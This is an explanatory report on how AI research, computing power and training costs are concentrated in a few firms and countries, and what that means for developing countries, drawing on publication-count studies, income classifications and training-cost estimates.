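# The concentration of AI research and computing power, and what it means for developing countries

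## What is concentrated, and why it may matter for poorer countries

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human judgment, such as answering questions, translating, writing computer code or reading a medical scan. People in almost every country now use it, but far fewer build it. Most of the leading listed AI companies are headquartered in the United States or China, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and so are prominent private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A few other economies play narrow but important roles in the supply chain. Taiwan leads in chipmaking, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and South Korean firms specialise in memory chips.

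The World Bank says that firms and governments in poorer countries may come to depend on technology they do not control, but that they can also adapt systems on which others have already spent billions of dollars. Which effect matters more depends on what is concentrated, since research, computing power, ownership and profit are not necessarily concentrated in the same companies or countries.

### Models, training and inference

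An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output the model gives for any input. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model, compares the output with the data, and adjusts the weights so that the next output comes a little closer, repeating this a vast number of times. Inference is running a trained model to get an answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a chatbot uses inference to answer a farmer who sends it a photograph of a sick maize plant.

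Both training and inference require compute, the processing power that chips and related hardware supply. Much of it is in very large cloud data centres run by companies known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it questions over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data for a particular task or language. Llama, Qwen and Mistral are well-known families of open-weight models. The download may be free, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to run the model.

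### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Until about 2012, as Ahmed and Wahed explain in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), AI researchers mostly trained their programs on the same general-purpose processors and competed mainly on the quality of their ideas. That changed after the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs had to recognise objects in photographs. The winners had trained their program on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips then popular for video games and animation. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Few researchers had expected the result, and the method spread quickly. Large firms later began to design their own specialised AI chips.

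Ahmed and Wahed report that the compute used in AI research doubled about every two years up to 2011, and every 3.4 months from 2012. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) cite a later estimate that compute for large models doubles about every ten months. The faster rate means more than elevenfold growth a year and the slower one a little over twofold, but even at the slower rate, a laboratory with a flat budget falls behind.

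Ahmed and Wahed call the resulting gap between large technology firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide", and they found that lower-ranked universities lost ground at leading conferences while those firms gained it. Other writers use the phrase for a gap between countries. The two gaps do not always coincide, since a small American college may be short of compute even though the United States has more of it than any other country.

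### Fixed costs and repeated costs

Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays before it has any customers and which stays the same however many it gains. Vipra and Korinek include in this cost, for foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many purposes), the compute, the data, the salaries of scarce engineers, and energy and other infrastructure. Estimates of compute often cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Inference adds a small cost for each answer. Fine-tuning falls between the two, and the customer often already has the data for it, such as a hospital's treatment records.

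The arithmetic is simple. If F is the cost of training, N the number of answers the model gives over its life and c the cost of running one answer, then

average cost per answer = F ÷ N + c

Suppose F is $100 million, roughly the estimate that Vipra and Korinek cite for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and c is a tenth of a cent. A company that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 1.1 cents per answer. A newcomer that trains an equally good model but sells only 100 million answers has an average cost of just over a dollar, so it cannot match the incumbent's price without losing money.

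Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can serve it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek see the market for the most capable models as tending toward this, because training several models for the same tasks duplicates the largest expense. Incumbents also benefit because one general model can do tasks as different as planning a holiday and checking computer code. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a feedback loop in which access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation.

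No single winner has emerged so far. The World Bank reports that the lead in performance rankings has changed hands several times since early 2025, which looks more like the small group of producers that Vipra and Korinek also considered possible. They expected intense competition behind the frontier because costs are lower there and many more engineers have the necessary skills. Consistent with this, the World Bank counted more than 250 foundation models developed by at least 94 companies between 2018 and 2024, with more than half of the models released under some form of open licence.

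The cost structure can also benefit users. Once a developer has paid for training, serving one more customer costs little, whether the customer lives in California or Kenya. The World Bank bases its advice to poorer countries on this fact. It recommends that most countries start by adopting AI (using existing tools) and adapting it (fitting existing models to local languages and needs), rather than advancing it (building frontier models). However, Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant producer could still raise prices, or extend its power into the applications that other firms build on its model. Even small costs add up for a business that needs millions of answers a day.

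### Four meanings of "democratization"

Companies and researchers often say their work democratizes AI, usually without much explanation. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that use the word this way. In 59 percent of them, the authors did not say how democratization would happen, and in 75 percent they did not say what it was for. When they gave a goal, it was mainly wider access and use, especially by people without expertise.

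Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four things that people mean by the word:

- Wider use: more people can use AI tools, because the tools are cheap, easy to operate or already inside familiar software.
- Wider development: more people can help to design and build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
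- Shared profits: money that AI companies earn reaches people outside them, through taxes, donations or payments to those whose work went into the training data.
- Shared control: the people whom AI affects have a say in what companies build, release and restrict, for instance through legislation or citizens' assemblies.

Ahmed and Wahed quote the computer scientist Mark Riedl's definition, "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems". This sets a demanding standard for wider development of AI. Chatting with a model does not meet it, and fine-tuning a downloaded model meets it only in part. So a company cannot answer Ahmed and Wahed by pointing to its millions of users, and their evidence on who writes research papers does not show that the company is wrong about its users.

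The image generator Stable Diffusion was democratized in some senses but not in others. Its developer, Stability AI, let anyone download the model, modify it and run it on an ordinary consumer's graphics chip. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, argued that nobody knows better than the Vietnamese what is best for people in Vietnam. A programmer in Hanoi could use the model and build on it, which is democratization in the first two senses. But the company itself decided to release it, and as Seger and colleagues point out, Mostaque did not discuss who should make such a high-stakes decision. The release also gave the programmer no share in the company's earnings, and it left open whether artists should be paid when their pictures are used as training data.

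More of one kind of democratization can mean less of another. A tool for discovering medicines can also help to discover poisons, so a public with real control over it might vote to restrict its use to licensed laboratories and then share the medicines widely. For this reason Seger and colleagues put shared control ahead of the other three kinds, and suggest plainer terms such as "broad accessibility" for mere availability. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise holds that effective democratization requires democratic governance. That claim concerns legitimacy, while a country's income depends more directly on use, development and profits. Control also affects income when a foreign supplier can change its terms or withdraw a service.

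### From concentration to national income

Who owns a data centre in Virginia may affect a household's income in Malawi, but only through several steps, and different kinds of study are relevant to each step.

| Step | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Who does the research and trains the models? | Publication records, surveys of researchers, estimates of training costs and chip ownership |
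| Access | Who can get a capable model, at what price and on what terms? | Price and capability tracking, policy records |
| Use | Who uses AI, and for what? | Usage data, surveys of firms, estimates of which jobs AI could affect |
| Yield | Does use raise output, quality or earnings? | Field experiments |
| Profits | How much of the gain stays with users and workers, and how much goes to suppliers? | Company and trade accounts, growth models with explicit assumptions about ownership |

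Concentrated AI development does not necessarily limit access, because a developer may publish its models' weights or sell access cheaply. But people who have access to AI may still not use it. Researchers distinguish adoption, the actual use of AI, from exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or assist with a job's tasks whether or not anyone uses it. Whether exposure leads to adoption depends on electricity, internet connections, skills, local data and working institutions, which economists call complements. According to World Bank figures, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024.

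AI can also bring little benefit to those who use it, and a count of users would not show this. The World Bank describes a tool that screens photographs for an eye complication of diabetes. The tool rejected more than 20 percent of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in the training data.

The price of an AI service affects how much of the gain stays in the country that uses it. Suppose a service saves a shop in Nairobi $100 a month and costs $20, leaving the shop $80 better off. If a single foreign supplier could charge $90 for the same service, the shop would use it just as much and work just as efficiently, but only $10 of the gain would stay in Kenya. Marciniak's review, which draws mostly on European and American cases, describes how benefits may spread widely while decisions and returns remain concentrated. As a narrative review,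 it illustrates this pattern but does not measure its size. A country can also earn income by selling minerals or electronics to the AI industry, even if few of its own people use AI.

Poorer countries can also gain without converging with richer ones. Convergence means that they grow faster than richer countries and so narrow the income gap. Even then, the gap narrows as a ratio before it narrows in dollars. If a country with an income of $5,000 per person grows by 4 percent and one with $50,000 grows by 2 percent, the ratio of their incomes falls from 10 to 9.8, but the difference rises from $45,000 to $45,800.

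### Which countries count as developing

Here, "developing countries" means those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, based on gross national income (GNI) per person. GNI counts what a country's residents earn at home and abroad, so it excludes profits that foreign companies take out of the country. For July 2026 to June 2027, a country is low-income if its GNI per person in 2025 was $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that (Our World in Data, *World Bank income groups*, 2026).

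The World Bank converts incomes to dollars with a method that smooths out swings in exchange rates, and it adjusts the thresholds between income classes each year for inflation. A country can still change class for reasons that have little to do with growth. *Who moves up and why?* (World Bank, 2026) lists six countries that rose in July 2026. Togo was one of them, mainly because a new census reduced its estimated population by 11.7 percent. Jordan rose after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought.

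China was not among the six. Its GNI per person in 2025 was $14,230, according to an Our World in Data text that Human Progress republished. That was $145 below the high-income line, so China is still an upper-middle-income country, and a developing one by this definition. It was about as close in 2021, when it fell about $150 short, but the gap was more than $1,000 in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club*. Zhou and Ouyang (2026), in *High-income status seen around corner*, quote a Chinese policy economist who expects China to cross the line within one or two years.

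China is classed as a developing country but is also one of the two main centres of AI, so figures for developing countries can depend heavily on whether they include it. Of the 6.8 billion people the World Bank counts in low- and middle-income countries, about 1.4 billion are Chinese. The Bank also finds that developing countries supply about half of world exports of products for building AI systems, and China is the largest exporter among them, ahead of Mexico and Malaysia. On the Bank's figures for 2025, China, Myanmar, Thailand and India together produced about 77 percent of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in chips and magnets. Without China, the other three produced 7.5 percent. Excluding China also reduces developing countries' share of gallium, another chip material, from at least 99 percent to at most 1 percent, but their share of tantalum, which comes mostly from central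 Africa, only falls from 96 percent to about 93 percent.

China has the most effect on totals and population-weighted averages. It makes little difference to an average that gives every country equal weight, because it is one of more than a hundred countries. If China crosses the high-income threshold, the next update, in July 2027, could move it into the high-income group. That reclassification alone would remove about a fifth of the people and most of the AI industry from any "developing country" total that uses the latest income classes.

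## Publication records: who writes AI research

Research papers list their authors and the institutions that employ them, so they provide a long and detailed record of who builds AI. The most influential computer science papers usually appear at annual conferences rather than in journals, and reviewers for the leading conferences reject most submissions. Ahmed and Wahed used this record to test whether the rise of deep learning had shifted AI research toward large firms and elite universities.

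### Estimating what would have happened without deep learning

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these are AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML for machine learning, CVPR for computer vision (programs that interpret images) and ACL for language processing. The other 47 cover subjects such as cryptography, operating systems and user interface design. Ahmed and Wahed sorted the authors' employers into groups. One group was the 46 technology companies on Fortune magazine's 2018 list of the world's 500 largest firms, and they divided universities into several tiers using the QS World University Rankings. A group received credit for a paper if at least one author worked at a company or university in it.

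Before 2012, firms had a similar share of papers at AI conferences and at the other conferences. Afterwards their share rose at all ten AI conferences, with no consistent trend elsewhere. To find out how much of this was due to deep learning, the two authors estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the 2012 ImageNet result. This counterfactual can't be observed, so they used the generalized synthetic control method, which the political scientist Yiqing Xu introduced in 2017.

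The method uses conferences that deep learning did not affect to predict what would have happened at those it did. It assumes that conferences share a few underlying trends, such as a general growth in corporate research, and that each conference follows these trends to a different degree. The equation is

Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

where i is a conference, t is a year, and

- Yᵢₜ is the number of papers from the group, for example from universities ranked 201–300;
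- δᵢₜ is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, and θᵢₜ is the effect of deep learning;
- xᵢₜ is the total number of papers at the conference, and β is how many more papers the group has for each extra paper in total;
- fₜ stands for the shared trends, and λᵢ for how strongly the conference follows them;
- αᵢ is the conference's usual level, ηₜ is whatever affected all conferences that year, and εᵢₜ is chance.

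The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the shared trends, the year effects and β from the 47 non-AI conferences alone.
2. For each AI conference, use the years before 2012 to work out its usual level and how strongly it followed each trend.
3. Combine these to predict the group's papers at that conference for each year from 2012 to 2019, as if deep learning had not taken off.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual number, and average the differences over all AI conferences and years.
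5. Repeat the procedure on 2,000 simulated versions of the data to get a margin of error.

The table gives the results in papers per AI conference per year, relative to the counterfactual. The second column uses the count described above. The third divides the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | At least one author | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
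| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

For comparison, the average conference in the full set of 57 had 23 papers a year from the technology firms, 67 from the top 50 universities and 20 from universities ranked 201–300. The averages don't show how steeply the firms' gain rose, from a small number of papers per AI conference in 2012–2014 to about 180 in 2019.

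Large companies outside the technology industry gained nothing. Firms too small for the Fortune list gained 16 papers. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this gain to technology companies such as Baidu, Nvidia, Uber and SenseTime. When they left out the ten largest technology firms, the gain for all firms fell from 47 papers to 20.

### What the counts mean

The gains of firms and elite universities overlap, because many of the additional papers are joint work. Firms published only 8 more papers per conference per year on their own, but 41 more with universities. Of those 41, 26 involved a top 50 university and only 4 involved one ranked 301–500. Large technology firms and top 50 universities wrote 21 more papers together, so about half of the firms' gain and half of the elite universities' gain came from the same papers.

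Dividing the credit avoids this double counting. Suppose Yann LeCun, who worked at both New York University and Facebook, wrote a paper with a researcher at Google. The simpler count gives one full paper to the technology firms and another to New York University's tier, but with divided credit the firms get three quarters of a paper and the university a quarter. Dividing the credit roughly halves the gains at the top, and universities ranked 51–200 now lose ground too. Many of their researchers may still be publishing at AI conferences, but as junior partners on papers with larger teams.

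"Fewer papers" here means fewer than the counterfactual, so the actual number may still have risen. AI conferences grew enormously in these years, and the prediction accounts for their size. In the model for universities ranked 201–300, each additional paper at a conference is associated with about 0.126 more papers from that tier. If a conference grew from 400 papers to 1,400, the model would therefore predict 126 more papers from these universities, other things being equal. With a shortfall of 14, they would still have 112 more than before. They lost share, which matters for influence over the field, but the estimate does not show that they did less AI research.

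The loss is also modest for each institution, at about 1.4 papers per university per year (fourteen papers at each of ten conferences, spread over a hundred universities). The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 24 papers per conference. The results also depend somewhat on the ranking used. With the US News ranking, the top 50's gain fell to 19 papers and the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer statistically significant, though the loss for those ranked 201–300 stayed at about 15.

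### Was compute the cause?

Few people expected the ImageNet result, so 2012 is a better starting point than most events in the history of a technology. Ahmed and Wahed also ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They first applied the method to two software engineering conferences and found no jump in technology firms' papers after 2012. They then set the date of the breakthrough to 2009 and found no effect before 2012. Both published tests concern technology firms, so they are stronger evidence that firms gained than that universities lost.

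However, the comparison conferences include three on robotics and others on web search and computer graphics, all fields that also took up deep learning. If deep learning led firms to increase their presence at these conferences too, the true effect is larger than the estimate. If firms instead moved researchers from those fields into AI, the estimate is too high, a possibility the authors acknowledge.

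A more serious difficulty is that deep learning made large datasets and people with scarce skills more valuable, as well as compute, and firms had more of all three. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Even with a perfectly clean shock in 2012, researchers could therefore estimate only the effect of deep learning as a whole, not the effect of compute alone.

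To link the split to compute in particular, they analysed the wording of abstracts from AAAI, a general AI conference, for 2012 to 2018. They used a standard measure called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document but rare in the others:

TF-IDF = (uses of the word ÷ all words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ documents that contain the word)

The study found that technology firms used terms such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network" more than universities did. Firms and top 50 universities mentioned GPUs more than universities ranked 301–500 did. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and about older methods that need less processing power, such as support vector machines. Results were similar for NeurIPS abstracts.

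This shows that the groups worked on different topics, and compute is one plausible reason. But a professor may keep using support vector machines because she knows them, and a deep learning paper may need only one inexpensive GPU. The words "GPU" and "computational cost" are better evidence, though they reflect what authors chose to mention and not the compute they had. Ahmed and Wahed also tested whether the firms' gains tracked the growth of compute, using an OpenAI series on the compute behind the best-known models. That series has only one worldwide figure for each year, so anything else that grew quickly in AI after 2012, such as salaries or private datasets, could produce the same pattern.

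*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates compute directly. It covers about 650 notable models, meaning models that were highly cited, historically important or better than any before them, and picks out the quarter that used the most compute for their period. University teams working alone built about 65 percent of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, firms working alone built 81 percent of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, firms alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

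At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 percent of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. These figures are strong evidence that universities have dropped out of research that requires the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues see other reasons besides compute. Large clusters of chips need dedicated engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and many academics are interested in questions that need little compute.

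They also counted compute-related words in about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, across 25 subfields. Where these words became 10 percent more common, the share of papers by academics alone fell by 1.7 percent, and by 2.8 percent in language modelling. The result held when they changed the list of words, but the list includes "size", "memory" and "months", so the count has the same weakness as the earlier text analysis. Surveys that ask researchers whether compute limits their work are a more direct test.

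Ahmed and Wahed wrote about the subject again in 2023, with Neil Thompson, in the *Science* article *The growing influence of industry in AI research*. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites that article on the computing power and data that large technology firms hold, and on the risk that public needs are neglected when industry dominates.

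### Industry's share since 2019

The trend in the original study did not continue steadily. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took authors' employers directly from 20,549 papers at two of the ten AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, for 2010 to 2023. They found that 1,919 of the papers, or 9 percent, were joint work by universities and firms. This share changed little until 2017, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then declined. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, also reports a recent fall in the share of empirical papers with an industry author.

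A fall in firms' share of papers is hard to interpret, because universities may have increased their output faster or firms may be publishing less of their work. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to withhold their most advanced models. A firm that stops publishing is missing from paper counts even if it does more research than before, so counts for recent years probably understate firms' role.

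Companies' measured share of AI research depends as much on which papers are counted as on the period. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied papers on arXiv, a website where almost any competent researcher can post work without waiting for peer review. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers there between 2015 and 2019, and in just under a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because other researchers were posting more; the companies had not cut back. Before this fall, companies had spent years gaining share at conferences that select a small number of papers.

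Joint papers also raise the question of whether firms or academics direct the research. In about 80 percent of the joint papers Yamauchi and Katsurai examined, the first author, who usually writes most of the paper, worked at a university. They also trained a language model to tell joint papers from purely academic ones by their abstracts. It did only slightly better than guessing, so they conclude that the content differs little. That could mean firms leave academics free to choose their subjects, or that academics have come to work on the same subjects as firms. Zhao and colleagues found that academic and industry research on language processing grew more alike between 2000 and 2022, especially after major technical changes, a finding consistent with either explanation.

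Klinger and colleagues tested whether the field as a whole had narrowed. They sorted the papers into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly research was spread across the topics and how much the topics differed. On most of their measures, diversity rose after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017. Research involving companies was consistently less diverse. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising and GPU performance, and academics more on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft were among the institutions with the narrowest research, although the margins of error for single institutions were wide.

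If this pattern persists, it could affect poorer countries in a way that author counts don't show. A method that diagnoses disease from little data may be more useful to a rural clinic than a better way to place advertisements, but it has less commercial appeal.

Research helps outsiders only if they can use the results. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81 percent of purely academic teams published their code, and estimated that the rate was about 32 percentage points lower for purely industrial teams. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that this gap has since reversed, with industry papers documenting their work more thoroughly than academic ones from about 2018.

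### From universities to countries

The estimates for university tiers do not compare rich countries with poor ones. A university ranked 250th may be in Germany or in Brazil, and the tiers stop at 500, which excludes nearly every university in low-income countries. The finding that lower-ranked universities lost ground therefore applies to universities that still rank high by world standards. Of the 46 technology firms, eight are Chinese and none comes from any other developing country.

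*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) counts AI publications by country. It covers publications of all kinds, not only those at leading conferences, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. The table shows percentages of the world total, and its last row is 100 minus the sum of the others.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
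|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| United States | 27.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union (27 members) | 29.5 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| India | 1.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore | 23.1 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Rest of the world | 13.8 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

By this count, developing countries write a large part of the world's AI research. China and India alone accounted for 46 percent in 2025, up from 6 percent in 2000. Without China, the share of developing countries in 2025 was between 10 percent (India alone) and 28 percent (India and the rest of the world). The true figure must be well below the upper limit, because the rest of the world includes rich economies such as Australia, Switzerland and Taiwan.

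The data are rough because the database records authors' institutions for only about half of AI publications and the figures for 2025 are provisional. China's share fell from 29 percent to 17 percent between 2010 and 2015, then doubled. These swings are so abrupt that changes in what the database covers may explain part of them.

The result also depends on which journals and conferences are counted. Hung finds that China caught up with the United States around 2005. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) uses about 494,000 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals, and in its data China did not overtake the United States until 2018. In 2016 the United States still had the largest share of the most cited 5 percent of papers, at 28 percent. China has since taken the lead in Hung's broader category of high-impact work, which covers roughly the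 most cited quarter. Citations measure attention, not quality, and researchers in a large national community have more colleagues to cite them.

China's rise means that Western countries do not dominate AI research, at least as measured by publications. Among the EU and the eight separate countries in the table, publishing is about as concentrated as it was 25 years ago, though the leader has changed. Hung measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares and so gives large players extra weight. Four equal players score 2,500, and one player with everything scores 10,000. The index for this group rose from 1,948 in 2020 to 2,578 in 2025. Applying the same formula to the figures for 2000 gives about 2,440. The rest of the world gained share until about 2020 and then lost some of it.

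China's expansion may also explain some of the gain after 2012 that the synthetic control method attributes to deep learning, because that expansion might have favoured AI conferences anyway. Chinese researchers were already strong in computer vision in the 2000s, as Zhou and colleagues show, and the Chinese government later increased its support for AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are among the 46 large technology firms in Ahmed and Wahed's study.

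A few institutions stand out in China, as in the United States. Of the ten universities and academies with the most joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, eight are in mainland China, one in Singapore and one in the United States. The two leading companies are Microsoft Research Asia, with 612 papers, and Alibaba, with 544. Microsoft's laboratory is in China but belongs to an American firm. Its papers count as Chinese by location and American by ownership, so tables of national output cannot show who will profit from such work.

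### Developing countries other than China

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania remain under-represented at the leading AI conferences, with China as an exception. India produced nearly a tenth of AI publications in 2025, but no Indian institution is among the ten most active universities or the ten most active companies in the joint papers from AAAI and IJCAI. Neither list includes an institution from Africa, Latin America or elsewhere in South Asia.

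Catching up may be slow even for countries that invest. Zhou and colleagues measured specialisation by revealed comparative advantage, a topic's share of a country's papers divided by its share of the world's papers. If robotics made up 12 percent of a country's AI papers and 4 percent of the world's, the ratio would be 3. Any ratio above 1 counts as a specialisation. They treated two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both.

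From one decade to the next, countries were more likely to develop new specialisations in topics related to their existing strengths. Papers close to those strengths were also more likely to be highly cited, with about four times the chance at the high end of the closeness scale as at the low end. A country with few established topics has fewer strengths to build on. These are correlations, though, and countries with many specialisations usually also have more money and researchers. The study shows detailed profiles only for the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany and France, which together wrote 60 percent of the papers, and its data end in 2021.

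Zhou and colleagues found that the odds of being among the most cited 5 percent were 24 percent higher for papers with authors from more than one country, and 34 percent higher for papers with a company author. These figures adjust for team size, year, subfield and closeness to national strengths. Such teams' better equipment may partly explain the differences, but companies may also pick partners who were already promising.

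Publication databases can miss work from poorer countries. Klinger and colleagues could not identify the institutions behind some papers, and noticed that some of these institutions were little-known institutes in developing countries. Datasets limited to elite conferences leave out even more of this work.

Brazil, for example, has its own AI conference, BRACIS, which published 1,032 papers between 2015 and 2025. According to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), only 7 percent had an author from industry, although the yearly share roughly doubled. Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, published the most papers of any company, followed by IBM and then by Maritaca AI and NeuralMind, two Brazilian start-ups that work on Portuguese language processing. Almost all of the start-ups' papers have appeared since 2023. This research would not appear in a study of the 57 leading conferences, but it may be closer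 to what Brazilian users need.

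## Cost and chip estimates: who can afford to train leading models

A paper for a conference such as BRACIS may take little more than its authors' time, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers rarely publish the exact amount, so researchers estimate it from the size of the training run. They use the financial accounts of chipmakers and their customers to estimate who has enough chips.

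### The cost of a training run

Training takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can work out roughly how many. The cost then depends on two more numbers:

cost = operations ÷ effective operations per chip-hour × price of a chip-hour

The word "effective" allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. On paper, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. In practice a developer might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the calculation is:

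1. One chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
2. The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸, or about 350 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips it would last nearly five months.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $0.7 billion.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and lists it as the largest known training run. It puts the cost at $490 million, or 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each. The price per chip-hour is the same as in the example above, so the difference in cost comes from the number of chip-hours. That number implies that each chip did about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The chip-hour estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

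Cost estimates are sensitive to their inputs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied Chinese developers that use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assumed that developers get 15 to 35 percent of the chip's full speed in the main part of training and pay $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations could cost from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

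Newer models probably took more operations to train. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos and another frontier model, based on 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of full speed. It assumes a less precise number format, which makes the same chip about twice as fast. At $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs only about a quarter more than the first example, despite using 2.6 times as many operations. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

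| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $2.00 | $0.7 billion |
| Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million | about $2.00 | $0.49 billion |
| Possible 2026 frontier run | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 430 million | $2.00 | $0.9 billion |
| The same run after a 30 percent price rise | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 430 million | $2.60 | $1.1 billion |

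### Renting chips and buying them

A company that owns its chips doesn't pay rent, so researchers need another way to price its training runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year, because better ones keep coming onto the market. Their formula is

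hardware cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the rate at which value falls at any moment, which works out at 28 percent over a full year. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000. An hour of training then costs about $1.50 plus electricity. For Grok 4, a calculation of this kind gives Epoch AI the same $490 million as the rental method.

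By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, including electricity. The chips and other hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The first figure is much smaller because a three-month run uses up only about 8 percent of the hardware's value, and the owner can then use the hardware for other work. Renting costs, on average, about twice what this method estimates, which brings GPT-4 closer to the $100 million that Vipra and Korinek cite. A newcomer with no chips has to rent them or find the $800 million, so the $40 million better reflects the cost to an established company.

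Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute at the time of its release. Training costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (margin of error 2.0 to 2.9). They predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports faster growth in more recent years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Costs rise more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more compute each year.

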